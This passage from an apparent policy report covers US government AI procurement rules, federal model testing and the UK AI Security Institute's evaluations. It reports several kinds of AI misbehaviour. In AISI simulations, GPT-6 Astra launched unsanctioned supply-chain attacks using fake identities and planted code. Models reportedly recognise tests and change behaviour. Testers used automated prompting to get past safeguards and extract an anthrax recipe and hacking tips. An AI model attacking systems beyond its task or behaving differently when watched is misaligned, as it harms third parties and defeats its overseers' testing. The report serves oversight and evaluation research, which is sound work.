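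| American AI | American systems only, with no foreign components | Maximise use of US-controlled models. Incidental foreign components allowed | Contractors need not pass foreign-control rules down to fully open models or open-source components |
| Incident reporting | Security incidents within 72 hours, then daily updates | Incidents within 72 hours, and any known breach of the clause by a supplier | Material violations of the clause within 72 hours |
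| Unbiased AI | "Commercial efforts" to be truthful and neutral. Contractor pays closing-down costs if it fails | Ban on partisan judgements extends to training data and hidden instructions. Written notice first, and a cap on costs | "Reasonable efforts" to be accurate and objective. Costs capped at 25% of the order |
| Flow-down to other companies | Contractor answers for any company whose AI it supplies | Separate terms for developers, operators, integrators and service providers | Applies to subcontractors that handle government data |

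The March draft of the clause would have given civilian agencies what Hegseth wanted. It took priority over a vendor's own terms, so a usage policy like Anthropic's would not have limited an agency's lawful use of the vendor's AI.

The ban on refusals barred vendors from letting their discretionary policies stop the model from answering, but it did not require them to retrain the model or change its weights. A company would have had to switch off a filter that blocked a lawful request, but it could apparently have left in a refusal the model had learned in training. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention ran into refusals in 2025 when it used the ordinary commercial version of Claude for public health work. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem, and nothing in the court record suggests the agency was unhappy with the result.

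In June GSA limited the government's licence to the purposes in each contract or order. Law firms disagree about whether it kept the ban on refusals. Letson and colleagues list the ban among the provisions that stayed largely the same, while the firm Wiley, in *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026), reports that GSA removed it.

The narrower licence makes an agency's ability to specify what it needs more important. If a benefits office buys a chatbot to answer questions about claims, its licence may not cover later using the same model to look for fraud. The Pentagon's preferred wording avoids this problem, because a buyer with a licence for every lawful use doesn't have to predict what it will need. But that buyer has one less reason to ask the developer beforehand what the model does badly.

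The rules on foreign AI became much easier to follow. Software often contains open-source code from many countries, so few vendors could have met a total ban on foreign components. The final text relaxes the rules for fully open models, whose developers publish their code and training data as well as their weights. It does not relax them in the same way for open-weight models such as Kimi K3, which come without the code and data.

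The March rule on incidents partly replaced the reporting clause that OMB dropped in 2025. GSA took the rule's definition of an incident from federal information security law, so the rule would cover a leak or a break-in but probably not a chatbot that gave dangerous advice. The law firm Alston & Bird summarised a public hearing in July and recorded a suggestion that companies should also report behaviour that a model initiates itself.

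Dangerous advice could fall under a separate rule on changes to the model, which survived all three versions. A contractor has seven days to report a change that materially weakens a model's safeguards, makes its answers less truthful or increases bias. This addresses unannounced updates that can make an earlier test worthless. However, the contractor initially decides whether a change is material, and a reseller such as Carahsoft depends on the developer to tell it about changes.

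### What companies won and lost

GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer. It then made several changes that matched them, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). A GSA spokesperson said the revisions reflected the agency's consultation with commenters. The comments therefore probably caused many of the changes, although GSA rarely tied an edit to a particular company.

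Nvidia is among those most likely to have changed the text. It argued that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship", and GSA replaced the four supply-chain roles with a test based on who handles government data. Contractors had also complained that they often can't impose terms on the publisher of an open-weight model because they have no contract with it. The new test makes sense for data protection, but if a cloud company runs a model on its own servers and the developer never sees the data, the clause may not apply to the developer, who knows most about how the model behaves.

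GSA also made concessions on disclosure and costs. In June it added a rule that contractors don't have to disclose source code, model weights or trade secrets. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) interprets this as a response to industry concerns. The June draft also capped what a contractor pays towards shutting down a system after the government terminates the contract for cause, but left the percentage blank. The final text set the cap at 25% of the affected order.

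On a $2 million order, the contractor would pay at most $500,000. If moving 10,000 people to another product cost $200 each, as in the earlier example, the total would be $2 million and the agency would have to pay $1.5 million of it, even if the contractor was at fault. On an order at OneGov's nominal price of $1, the cap would be 25 cents.

GSA made other changes in response to critics outside the industry. Its final definition closely resembles a test that Jessica Tillipman, the procurement law scholar, had proposed for when a vendor's records of how an agency uses a model deserve protection. These records can need protection because a vendor that sees thousands of an agency's prompts can learn what the agency is working on and what it might buy next, even if no single prompt reveals much.

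GSA removed most references to the "unbiased AI principles" from OMB's M-26-04, which companies and civil liberties groups had objected to. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reports that Tillipman welcomed the changes and said they showed how unworkable the requirement was. But agencies can still ask vendors for documents on how they follow the principles, and can test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said people could interpret that phrase very differently.

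GSA kept or tightened other terms. It kept the seven-day notice, which Menaka Kalaskar of Palantir had called "unworkable" at the July hearing. The June draft let agencies suspend a model until its supplier fixed any performance problems, but the final text lets them suspend it at any time. GSA also extended the clause to document and productivity tools, though in June it had exempted language models in word processors.

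Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule. Kalaskar warned that the main developers might reject GSA's terms, which would force agencies to buy the best models through other contracts, according to FedScoop's *Despite revisions, GSA’s proposed AI acquisition rule still falls short, stakeholders say* (2026). The warning was plausible in July, but Anthropic expanded its GSA agreement eight days after the final clause took effect, even though it had more reason than most to be wary.

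Kalaskar also objected that no statute requires the clause. GSA issued it as a class deviation, a change to its regulation that takes effect before the formal rulemaking. The memo containing the clause is part of a wider effort to cut purchasing rules. In the July version, *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*, GSA's senior procurement executive, Koses (2026), wrote that agencies must minimise rules that are neither based in statute or executive order nor essential to sound procurement. GSA can argue that this clause is essential, but it will have to take public comments again before making it permanent.

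### Who can check that companies comply

Much of the clause produces paperwork that an ordinary contracting officer can check. According to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, a prime contractor can demonstrate compliance by producing the terms it has passed to subcontractors, the subcontractors' written attestations and records of its own checks.

Checking whether the attestations are true takes different skills. Suppose a developer promises not to train its models on an agency's prompts. The agency could put invented facts in some prompts and see whether a later public model repeats them. A match would be strong evidence of a breach, but finding none would prove little, because a model doesn't reproduce everything it learns from. A thorough check would require access to training records, some of which the developer could try to withhold as trade secrets.

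An agency could check compliance with the seven-day rule more easily if it had its own tests. If it ran the same 500 questions every week, it might notice a drop in accuracy that the supplier hadn't reported. It would also need someone who could tell a real decline from chance variation, and then find out whether the model, a filter or the agency's own instructions had changed.

GSA has given agencies the legal right to run such tests. The March draft let the government run automated tests, at any time and with its own questions, on the version of a model its staff use, and required contractors to provide the tools. Agencies did not have to reveal the questions, which makes it harder for developers to train models for them. Contractors objected to facing penalties under a standard they couldn't see. Both concerns are reasonable, and GSA could address them by publishing its scoring method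 and keeping the questions secret. A participant in the July hearing also raised the problem of models that recognise when they are being tested.

The right to test belongs to "the Government", which the March draft defined as any body entitled to buy through GSA. Hundreds of offices could test the same model, but the draft didn't make any of them responsible for it. A central team could test each new version once and share the results, which would save money and give small agencies evidence they couldn't produce themselves.

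GSA probably doesn't have enough people to do this across all its contracts. The clause creates work for data scientists but doesn't provide any. GSA closed 18F, its in-house technology consultancy, a year before it published the March draft, and officials in other departments told GAO that AI experts were scarce. Tillipman said at the July hearing that the effectiveness of the data rules depends on whether the people applying them can tell where the boundaries are. This evidence about GSA's current staff is indirect.

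An agency can use its new power to suspend a model at any time, even without evaluators. This could protect the public if a model started leaking data, because officials wouldn't have to wait for a full investigation. But it also lets an agency drop a model over a misleading test or a political complaint. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another digital rights group, welcomed the slimmer clause but told FedScoop that it still leaves officials a little room to coerce a vendor.

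## Testing models before agencies use them

A civilian agency can compare a model with rivals on GSA's USAi platform before its staff start using it. It can also check whether FedRAMP has approved the security of the service that runs the model. Since July 2026, agencies have been able to offer test data to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement laboratory, which uses the data to score models. None of this requires a contract with the developer.

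### Comparing models on USAi

GSA launched USAi as a free service in August 2025 so agencies could try several models before buying one. GSA's Technology Transformation Services runs it, according to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA to require agencies to pay for USAi* (2026). Staff can use a chatbot, programmers can connect their own software through an API, and managers get a console that tracks use and compares models. In November 2026, GSA's *API Documentation* listed 27 language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, though not every agency gets all of them.

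Before GSA adds a model, it runs three evaluations, which cover unsafe output such as hate speech, the quality of answers, and resistance to attack, according to FedScoop's *USAi tool lets agencies test for AI biases, GSA official says* (2025). To test resistance to attack, testers vary the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user types anything. They try the model with no system prompt, then an ordinary one, then a hostile one, Zach Whitman, GSA's chief AI officer, said in FedScoop's *Government coders are studying whether major AI models, including Grok, output hate* (2025). GSA approves models by "family", which saves time but gives less assurance about each new version.

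Once a model is on the platform, agencies can see how it scores for effectiveness and bias. These scores can help an agency draw up a shortlist, but they don't measure how well a model answers questions about disability benefits. To test that, the agency in the earlier example would have to use its own 500 questions. If it asked each of the 27 models every question ten times, it would send 135,000 requests. USAi accepts three requests a second from each user key, so the run would take at least 12.5 hours with one key, and marking the answers would take far longer.

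The agency would also have to test the setup it planned to use. USAi's chatbot has safety filters and a system prompt that instructs the model, among other things, to steer users away from polarising topics. The API has no such prompt, and GSA makes teams that build on it "fully responsible for security and safety". OpenAI's and xAI's models pass through a Microsoft content filter on the API, while Anthropic's, Google's and Meta's have only their developers' own safeguards. An agency that compares Grok with Claude through the API is therefore testing Grok with Microsoft's filter and Claude without it. If it then buys a commercial chatbot from either company, the instructions and filters will be different from those it tested. GSA advises teams to repeat their tests whenever they change the model, the prompts or the documents the model draws on.

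Agencies don't automatically learn from each other's results. Each gets its own copy of USAi, and GSA's chief information officer, David Shive, told FedScoop that GSA can't see the usage data of another agency's staff. It does collect broader information, such as which tools each agency uses and for what. In Nextgov/FCW's *GSA aims to publish results on USAi program, official says* (2026), Whitman promised a public report on the first six months, saying "we owe the public some transparency". GSA has arranged for CAISI to supply testing tools and advice, and the two plan to write checklists that any agency can use.

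### Paying for the test platform

Fifteen agencies were using USAi in April 2026. In June, a GSA official said more than 25 were using it and that GSA hoped to add another 60 by the end of the year, MeriTalk reported. On 1 September, GSA ended the free service and began charging agencies a platform fee plus the cost of their usage. GSA gave no details of the price when asked by Will (2026) for *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says*. In October, GSA's *Partnerships* page still described the rates as "currently being established".

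GSA wants to use the USAi fee to pay for security and growth so that it doesn't rely only on money from Congress. Ryan Palmer, who leads its AI architecture, argued in FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?* (2026) that agencies get good value because GSA handles "most of the boring work", including acquisition and testing. He has a point about repeated work, because if GSA runs the common safety tests once, 60 agencies don't each have to run them.

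But the fee may deter the comparisons that USAi was built to encourage. An agency can still get Gemini or Grok for less than 50 cents, so almost any platform fee would make testing them on USAi more expensive than buying them. A department short of money might skip the comparison and give everyone the cheap product. GSA could avoid this by keeping a small free allowance for agencies choosing between suppliers.

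### What FedRAMP checks

A model usually runs on a company's servers, so an agency that puts claimants' records into it needs to know that those servers are secure. The government created FedRAMP in 2011 so that agencies could share one security review of each cloud service. ProPublica, which investigated the programme in March 2026, described the route that Microsoft took for GCC High, its high-security office software for government:

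1. The company documents how its service protects data, including where it encrypts data moving between servers.
2. The company hires and pays an outside assessor, approved by FedRAMP, to check the service against federal standards.
3. An agency that wants the service does its own review and decides whether to use it.
4. FedRAMP staff examine the evidence, ask for anything missing and decide whether to authorise the service.
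5. Other agencies can rely on this work, but each still has to decide whether to accept the risk.

The process covers matters such as encryption and how quickly a company fixes security weaknesses, but not what a model tells people. A chatbot running on an authorised service could still give a claimant the wrong deadline.

FedRAMP also struggled to review the security of Microsoft's GCC High. In 2020 it asked Microsoft for diagrams of how data moved through the product. Over three years its staff spent 480 hours on the review and held 18 detailed technical sessions, but never got the diagrams they wanted. FedRAMP ended the review in October 2023 and restarted it the next year with a new team, which managed to examine only two of the product's many services. That team reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture".

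FedRAMP authorised GCC High anyway, on 26 December 2024, with conditions and a cover report warning of unknown risks. Agencies could already use the product during the review, and by then refusing it would have disrupted several of them. Microsoft told ProPublica that it had provided "comprehensive documentation" and stood by its products.

The assessors did not make up for FedRAMP's lack of information. A former reviewer told ProPublica that Coalfire and Kratos, two firms Microsoft had hired, privately admitted they couldn't get what they needed for a proper assessment. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to share such doubts confidentially because they might not want to include those doubts in a report for a paying client. Kratos denies that it would approve a product it couldn't fully vet, and Coalfire declined to comment. GSA, which houses FedRAMP, said the payment arrangement "does not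 create an inherent conflict of interest" for auditors who meet professional standards.

ProPublica's account of this review is well supported by internal records and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors. But the review is a single, unusually difficult case, and reviewers said Amazon and Google routinely supplied similar diagrams.

FedRAMP now has about two dozen employees and a $10 million annual budget, its lowest in a decade, yet it is issuing authorisations at a record pace. GSA says reforms have strengthened its oversight. It also told ProPublica that FedRAMP's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to give agencies the information to decide. That division of labour is reasonable if agencies have security experts. In a later article about AI purchasing, ProPublica argued that agencies often don't, which leaves the government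 relying on the companies' claims and on assessors the companies pay.

The rules for AI allow the same sequence as in the Microsoft case. GSA tells agencies that AI cloud providers must have FedRAMP authorisation or be "in the process of obtaining" it, so an agency can come to depend on a model before the security review is finished. The agency could protect itself by limiting the number of users and keeping sensitive data out until FedRAMP reaches a decision.

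### NIST's unpublished tests

NIST launched its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) in July 2026 to test models on data their developers haven't seen. Published tests can end up in a model's training data, and the model may then reproduce answers it couldn't have worked out. Suppose a model can work out 80% of the answers on a 500-question public test, but 100 of the questions and answers were in its training data. If it gets all of those right and 80% of the rest, it scores 84%. It would beat a rival that scored 82% with none of the questions in its training data, even though the rival is the better model.

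Organisations can give NIST an unpublished dataset and a task, or submit a model for testing. NIST publishes each model's scores with their margins of uncertainty, according to its road map (NIST, 2026). An agency that provided a few thousand old benefits claims could find out how several models handle them without building its own testing system. A developer could still tune its model to the scores by submitting version after version, but that is slower than training on the answers.

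So far AITE is too small to help most buyers. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists these three tests:

| Test | Trials | Measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading data used to control quantum dots, tiny semiconductor devices | 641 | Average squared error |
| Checking variations in the human genome from images | 10,000 | Average error rate |
| Spotting public safety events in images | 3,000 | A cost that combines misses and false alarms |

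NIST had results for only one model at launch, an openly available release from autumn 2025. It plans to accept "a very limited number" of new tests and models in the first phase, and will choose datasets partly by how easy they are to add. Participation is voluntary, so a developer can stay out if it expects a poor result. NIST's *FAQs* warn that scores on so few tasks may not generalize to new tasks.

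In August NIST separately published a draft method for organisations that want to design their own evaluations, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). An agency with a capable analyst may find this more useful in the short term than waiting for AITE to add a suitable test.

### Grok

xAI's Grok provides the clearest public record of federal testers questioning a frontier model that the government was buying. In July 2025 it gave antisemitic and pro-Hitler answers on the social media platform X, apparently because of a change to its system prompt. A planned GSA deal with xAI then fell through. GSA's safety team tested Grok 3 and Grok 4, tried to reproduce the answers and looked for their cause. The office of GSA's chief data officer concluded that Grok 4 met the team's guidelines, an unnamed official said in FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok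 after weeks of speculation* (2025). GSA announced its 42-cent offer that September.

But GSA did not put Grok on USAi. Safety concerns were the main reason, according to unnamed people quoted in The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot* (2026), published on 27 February. A GSA team had reported to senior officials that Grok's failures "reflect a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations", meaning that it was too willing to carry out harmful requests when it ran without protective instructions or filters. Officials were nevertheless told to add xAI's logo to USAi, which then displayed it without offering the model.

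Josh Gruenbaum, who led GSA's purchasing arm, told the newspaper that GSA had put Grok through "a comprehensive internal review process". He said GSA stood by its decision to "keep it on schedule", apparently meaning that Grok would stay in the Federal Supply Schedule catalogue. xAI did not respond to the newspaper's questions.

The favourable decision in September and the critical report could both be sound, because a model may behave well with a careful system prompt and badly without one. Nobody has published the scores that would show whether this was true of Grok. Agencies needed to know about the system prompt's effect because they could buy Grok through the 42-cent offer but could not compare it with other models on USAi.

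GSA later added Grok to USAi. Nextgov/FCW listed xAI among the platform's suppliers in April, but because the logo had appeared earlier, this is weak evidence that staff could use the model. By November the API documentation listed Grok 4, 4.3 and 4.6, but it included no explanation of what had changed since February. GSA kept Grok on sale throughout this period.

Testing may have had more effect at the Pentagon, at least for a time. The National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence agency, reviewed several models in November 2024 and found security problems in Grok that the others didn't have. The classified findings deterred some parts of the Pentagon from using it, people familiar with the review told The Wall Street Journal. But the Pentagon signed its 2025 agreement with xAI anyway, and in February 2026 it agreed to allow Grok in classified settings, according to GigaLaw's *Federal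 Agency Officials Warn About Safety for Grok Chatbot*. Officials may have had good reasons to accept the risk, such as having found Grok useful for playing an adversary in war games.

GSA's testers seem to have delayed adding Grok to a test platform without affecting its sale. A deal did fall through in 2025, but that was after a public scandal and before GSA had finished its tests. Publishing a summary of the results would have helped agencies decide for themselves, even if GSA still wanted to offer the model.

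### What a buyer can find out alone

| Question | What the agency can do | What it needs from the developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the model do our work well? | Test it on unpublished cases | Ordinary access |
| Is our finished chatbot safe? | Test it with its real instructions, filters and documents | Notice of later changes |
| Is the service secure? | Read the FedRAMP evidence | Complete documentation |
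| Had the model seen a public test? | Look for suspiciously good answers, or write a new test | Training records |
| What could it do without safeguards? | Try to get past them | A version with the safeguards removed |
| Does it behave differently when tested? | Disguise tests as ordinary work | Access to its internal workings |

An office that wants help drafting letters can learn most of what it needs to know by testing a model on its own cases. A government deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release needs to know more, including everything the model could do for a determined hacker, and ordinary access may not be enough to find out. GSA's new contract clause gives agencies a right to test but doesn't require contractors to hand over model weights or trade secrets. For deeper access, the government depends mostly on what developers agree to give specialist testers such as CAISI.

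## The UK AI Security Institute

Officials at five US agencies told GAO that AI experts were hard to find. The British government has gathered more than 100 technical staff in the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models before developers release them. AISI is the strongest test so far of whether a state can build its own expertise in frontier AI, but it still depends on the goodwill of the companies and the US government for access to the models.

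### From safety to security

In 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in Downing Street. In The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), he recalled that the pace of development had surprised even them, and said that "companies can't be left to mark their own homework." He launched the institute in November 2023 at a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park.

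The institute began as the AI Safety Institute. In February 2025 the Labour government renamed it, gave it a national security remit and dropped its work on bias, copyright and freedom of speech, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push* (2025). Full Fact, a fact-checking organisation, objected.

The narrower remit lets a small team concentrate on the worst dangers, but it makes AISI less useful to public buyers. A benefits office choosing a chatbot, for example, has more reason to worry about bias against some claimants than about whether the chatbot can help someone make anthrax.

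### Money and staff

The AI Security Institute (AISI) puts its funding at £66 million a year. That is almost six times the funding of CAISI, its American counterpart, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, and AISI has more than three times the staff. It is still small compared with the companies it tests. Anthropic's latest reported wage bill comes to £66 million about every five days.

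AISI also has priority access to public computing resources under a national programme worth more than £1.5 billion. AISI's share is smaller, but few government offices could run experiments on this scale.

Apart from senior leaders, AISI's staff earn at most £145,000 a year, while OpenAI's British subsidiary paid its staff an average of nearly £800,000 in 2025, excluding shares. AISI's top rate is roughly the same as the $200,000 maximum at the US Tech Force, so the British government has not solved its recruitment problem by paying more than the American one. AISI can offer engineers a job testing unreleased models, whereas the Tech Force's projects mostly involve modernising old systems. This may explain part of the difference in the expertise the two have built.

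The New York Times reported that many of AISI's staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages. Some call the job a "tour of duty", which suggests AISI may face the same problem as the Tech Force when these staff leave.

The institute's senior staff come largely from AI companies, universities and the intelligence services. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, and Chris Summerfield, the research director, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Jade Leung, who used to lead OpenAI's governance team, was both AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser until the government made her AISI's vice-chair and security adviser to its AI Taskforce. The Cabinet Office announced the move in September (*Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). Adam Beaumont, formerly the top AI officer at the signals intelligence agency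 GCHQ, was interim director in the first half of 2026. By November Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell were running the institute.

Ian Hogarth, the chair, was an early investor in Anthropic. After joining, he sold his stake to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and was approaching $900 billion by May 2026, so the sale probably cost him a great deal of money. The US Tech Force, by contrast, lets managers on leave from a company keep receiving its shares.

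### How a test works

AISI can't order a developer to submit a model, so it needs the developer's agreement for each test. Developers often give AISI access before release, and sometimes with safeguards switched off. For one OpenAI model, this meant disabling the classifiers, which are separate filters that block dangerous cyber activity.

The time AISI gets to test a model depends on the developer. It had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. It published its findings on Claude Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model in April 2026, although it may have had access before the announcement. AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Mythos Preview for safety testing.

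The tests fall into several groups:

- Cyber tests measure how much a model can help with an attack, or whether it can carry one out alone.
- Chemical and biological tests look for help with making weapons.
- Safeguard tests measure how much effort it takes to get past a model's refusals and filters.
- Autonomy tests cover abilities such as doing AI research, copying itself and evading control.

The New York Times watched four AISI experts test a chatbot's safeguards by asking it how to make anthrax. When it refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it produced a list of materials and a recipe. The same team got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. Xander Davies, who leads the team, said companies try to fix such faults and report back.

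AISI runs many of its tests on Inspect, software that it wrote and gives away. A test in Inspect has a set of tasks, a procedure for the model to attempt them, and a scorer that marks the results. Once an evaluator has written those parts, they can run the same test on another model with little extra work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) report in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that other national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, already use Inspect. The benefits office in the earlier example could use Inspect to run its 500 questions.

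AISI shares its findings with the developer and publishes some of them. But The New York Times reported that AISI keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies. An official buying a chatbot for a local council is unlikely to see that research.

### Breaking into simulated networks

AISI has published the most detail about its cyber tests. The simpler ones are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview succeeded at expert-level challenges 73% of the time. No model could complete any of them before April 2025.

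A real attack requires many such steps in a row, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. Mythos Preview was the first model to do so. It completed an average of 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

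| Results published | Model | Range | Complete attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 attempts |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower, which includes industrial equipment | None |
| May 2026 | Newer version of Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Newer version of Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
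| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The May results quoted in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) show why a government needs people who can interpret small samples. Successes doubled from three in ten attempts to six, but this is weak evidence that the newer version had improved, because two equally good versions would show a gap at least that large, in either direction, about a quarter of the time. The first successful attacks on Cooling Tower are better evidence.

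The score also depends on how much computing the tester pays for. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and Mythos Preview's performance was still improving at that limit. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports that AISI warned in July that cheaper tests could understate the risk. AISI added that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". An agency with a small testing budget could therefore conclude that a model is safer than it is.

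The Decoder reported that the latest models had saturated AISI's cyber tests by May. AISI built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency. In The Last Ones, the designers had planted weaknesses for the model to find. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes how the designers planted no route into Zero Energy, the hardest range, and had the network's design reviewed for security.

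The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved the Zero Energy cyber range in every completed run, by routes AISI hadn't intended to leave open. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI had expected the range to remain unsolved "for a lot longer".

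The result doesn't mean that any customer can use the model to break into a company, because OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, a setup mistake gave the model a head start, and no security team was watching the network. AISI had said in April that its future ranges would include active defenders. The NCSC nevertheless advised organisations to reassess their resilience now, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). That seems sensible, because many organisations also have no one watching their networks at night.

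### Attacks that nobody asked for

AISI also tests what models do without being told to. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI gave it a cybersecurity test and checked whether it would attack systems outside the test's limits. AI systems had recently attacked real targets in this way, and AISI had published an incident report about unsanctioned behaviour during cyber testing.

To avoid another incident, the testers used Petri, a tool that uses language models to simulate the whole environment. The tested model's commands get made-up responses, so they can't damage anything real. GPT-6 Astra created fake identities and put malicious code into simulated open-source projects. This is a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they trust. The model did this in 29.2% of the simulations (Constantin, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, 2026).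 The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that it carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5.

AISI chose scenarios that might lead the model to attack someone and turned off the classifiers designed to block such behaviour, so the 29.2% isn't an estimate of how often it would do so in ordinary use. The model may also have detected that the environment was invented. The comparison with older models is more informative. An agency about to give a programming agent access to its software would want to know about it, and couldn't learn it from a test of how well the agent writes code.

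### What developers do with the findings

AISI has identified dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that AISI found, Transformer reported. Neither lists any found by CAISI.

These credits are good evidence of AISI's skill, since a company has little reason to invent faults in its own product. But each developer writes its own card and decides how much to reveal, so the number of credits doesn't show how serious the faults were or whether the fixes worked.

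Examples of AISI stopping or delaying a release are harder to find. Anthropic had already decided to keep Mythos Preview from the public when AISI published its results. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra after AISI had tested it for unsanctioned attacks. AISI says its work supports companies' "safety-related decisions", and private advice could have changed a release without leaving a public record. The public evidence shows AISI helping companies fix their models, while the companies decide whether and when to release them.

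### Seventeen days without new models

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI. The request came just after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026).

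The White House wanted to secure American systems before the companies shared the models with partners, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). This makes some sense for a model that is very good at finding security flaws, because every additional user is another possible source of leaks. An American official also gave Politico a simpler reason: "Because they're American companies".

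The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed the request after 17 days. The White House and the companies did not immediately confirm this to Reuters, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). AISI's December results suggest that OpenAI, at least, is cooperating again, since an ordinary customer can't switch off the safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra.

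A gap of 17 days is long when developers release models every few weeks. It also revealed that AISI had planned around the goodwill of a few companies, which a foreign government could override with a request. More money or better staff wouldn't fix this weakness.

### The frontier AI bill

Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful AI models. More than two years later, AISI still has no legal power to make a company share a model, and giving it that power would take new legislation, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri noted in November 2026.

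In October the government announced other measures, including changes to existing legislation and a new way of responding to incidents, according to Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) presented them as protection against increasingly powerful AI. A month earlier, more than 70 MPs and peers had asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a bill by the Labour MP Alex Sobel that would ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach, according to Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*.

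There is a case for keeping testing voluntary. Companies gave AISI early access and let it test models without their safeguards before any law required them to. If a law listed exactly what they had to provide, some might provide only that. Company engineers also fix problems quickly because they see AISI's staff as colleagues who find useful bugs, and they might tell less to a regulator that could fine their companies.

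Because companies give AISI access voluntarily, they can decline a test when they expect a damaging result, which is when testing matters most. A law could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. This would work well against a reluctant company, but less well if the US government asked an American developer to withhold a model from AISI, because the developer might delay its British launch rather than defy its own government. British offices that already used the developer's models would then have to wait for the new one.

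### Testing models that outperform the testers

AISI's expertise is less valuable if a model can do things that the institute's testers can't follow. According to the online encyclopaedia article *AI Security Institute*, AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025 found that AI systems were outperforming PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge and helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work that would previously have been beyond them.

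In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) argues that oversight assumes the overseer can evaluate what it oversees. He compares six ways of governing AI, including AISI. When the AI is simple, as with software that predicts reoffending, a government can solve much of the problem by forcing the company to disclose how the software works. Rost argues that disclosure is not enough for frontier models, which can recognise a test and change their behaviour. He rated all six cases himself, and he acknowledges that the pattern could also come from weak institutions rather than from the gap in ability between the overseer and the AI.

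The cyber ranges show that a tester doesn't always have to be better than the model. GPT-6.2 Astra found routes that Zero Energy's designers had missed, but AISI could still tell whether it had taken over the network. Judging a model's work is harder when success has no clear sign, such as when the model proposes a new safety method or explains why it behaved well. Information about how developers trained their models might help, but The New York Times reported that AISI's researchers don't receive it. AISI, however, says it has "privileged access" to companies' development approaches. Both can be true if companies describe their methods in general terms but withhold the details.

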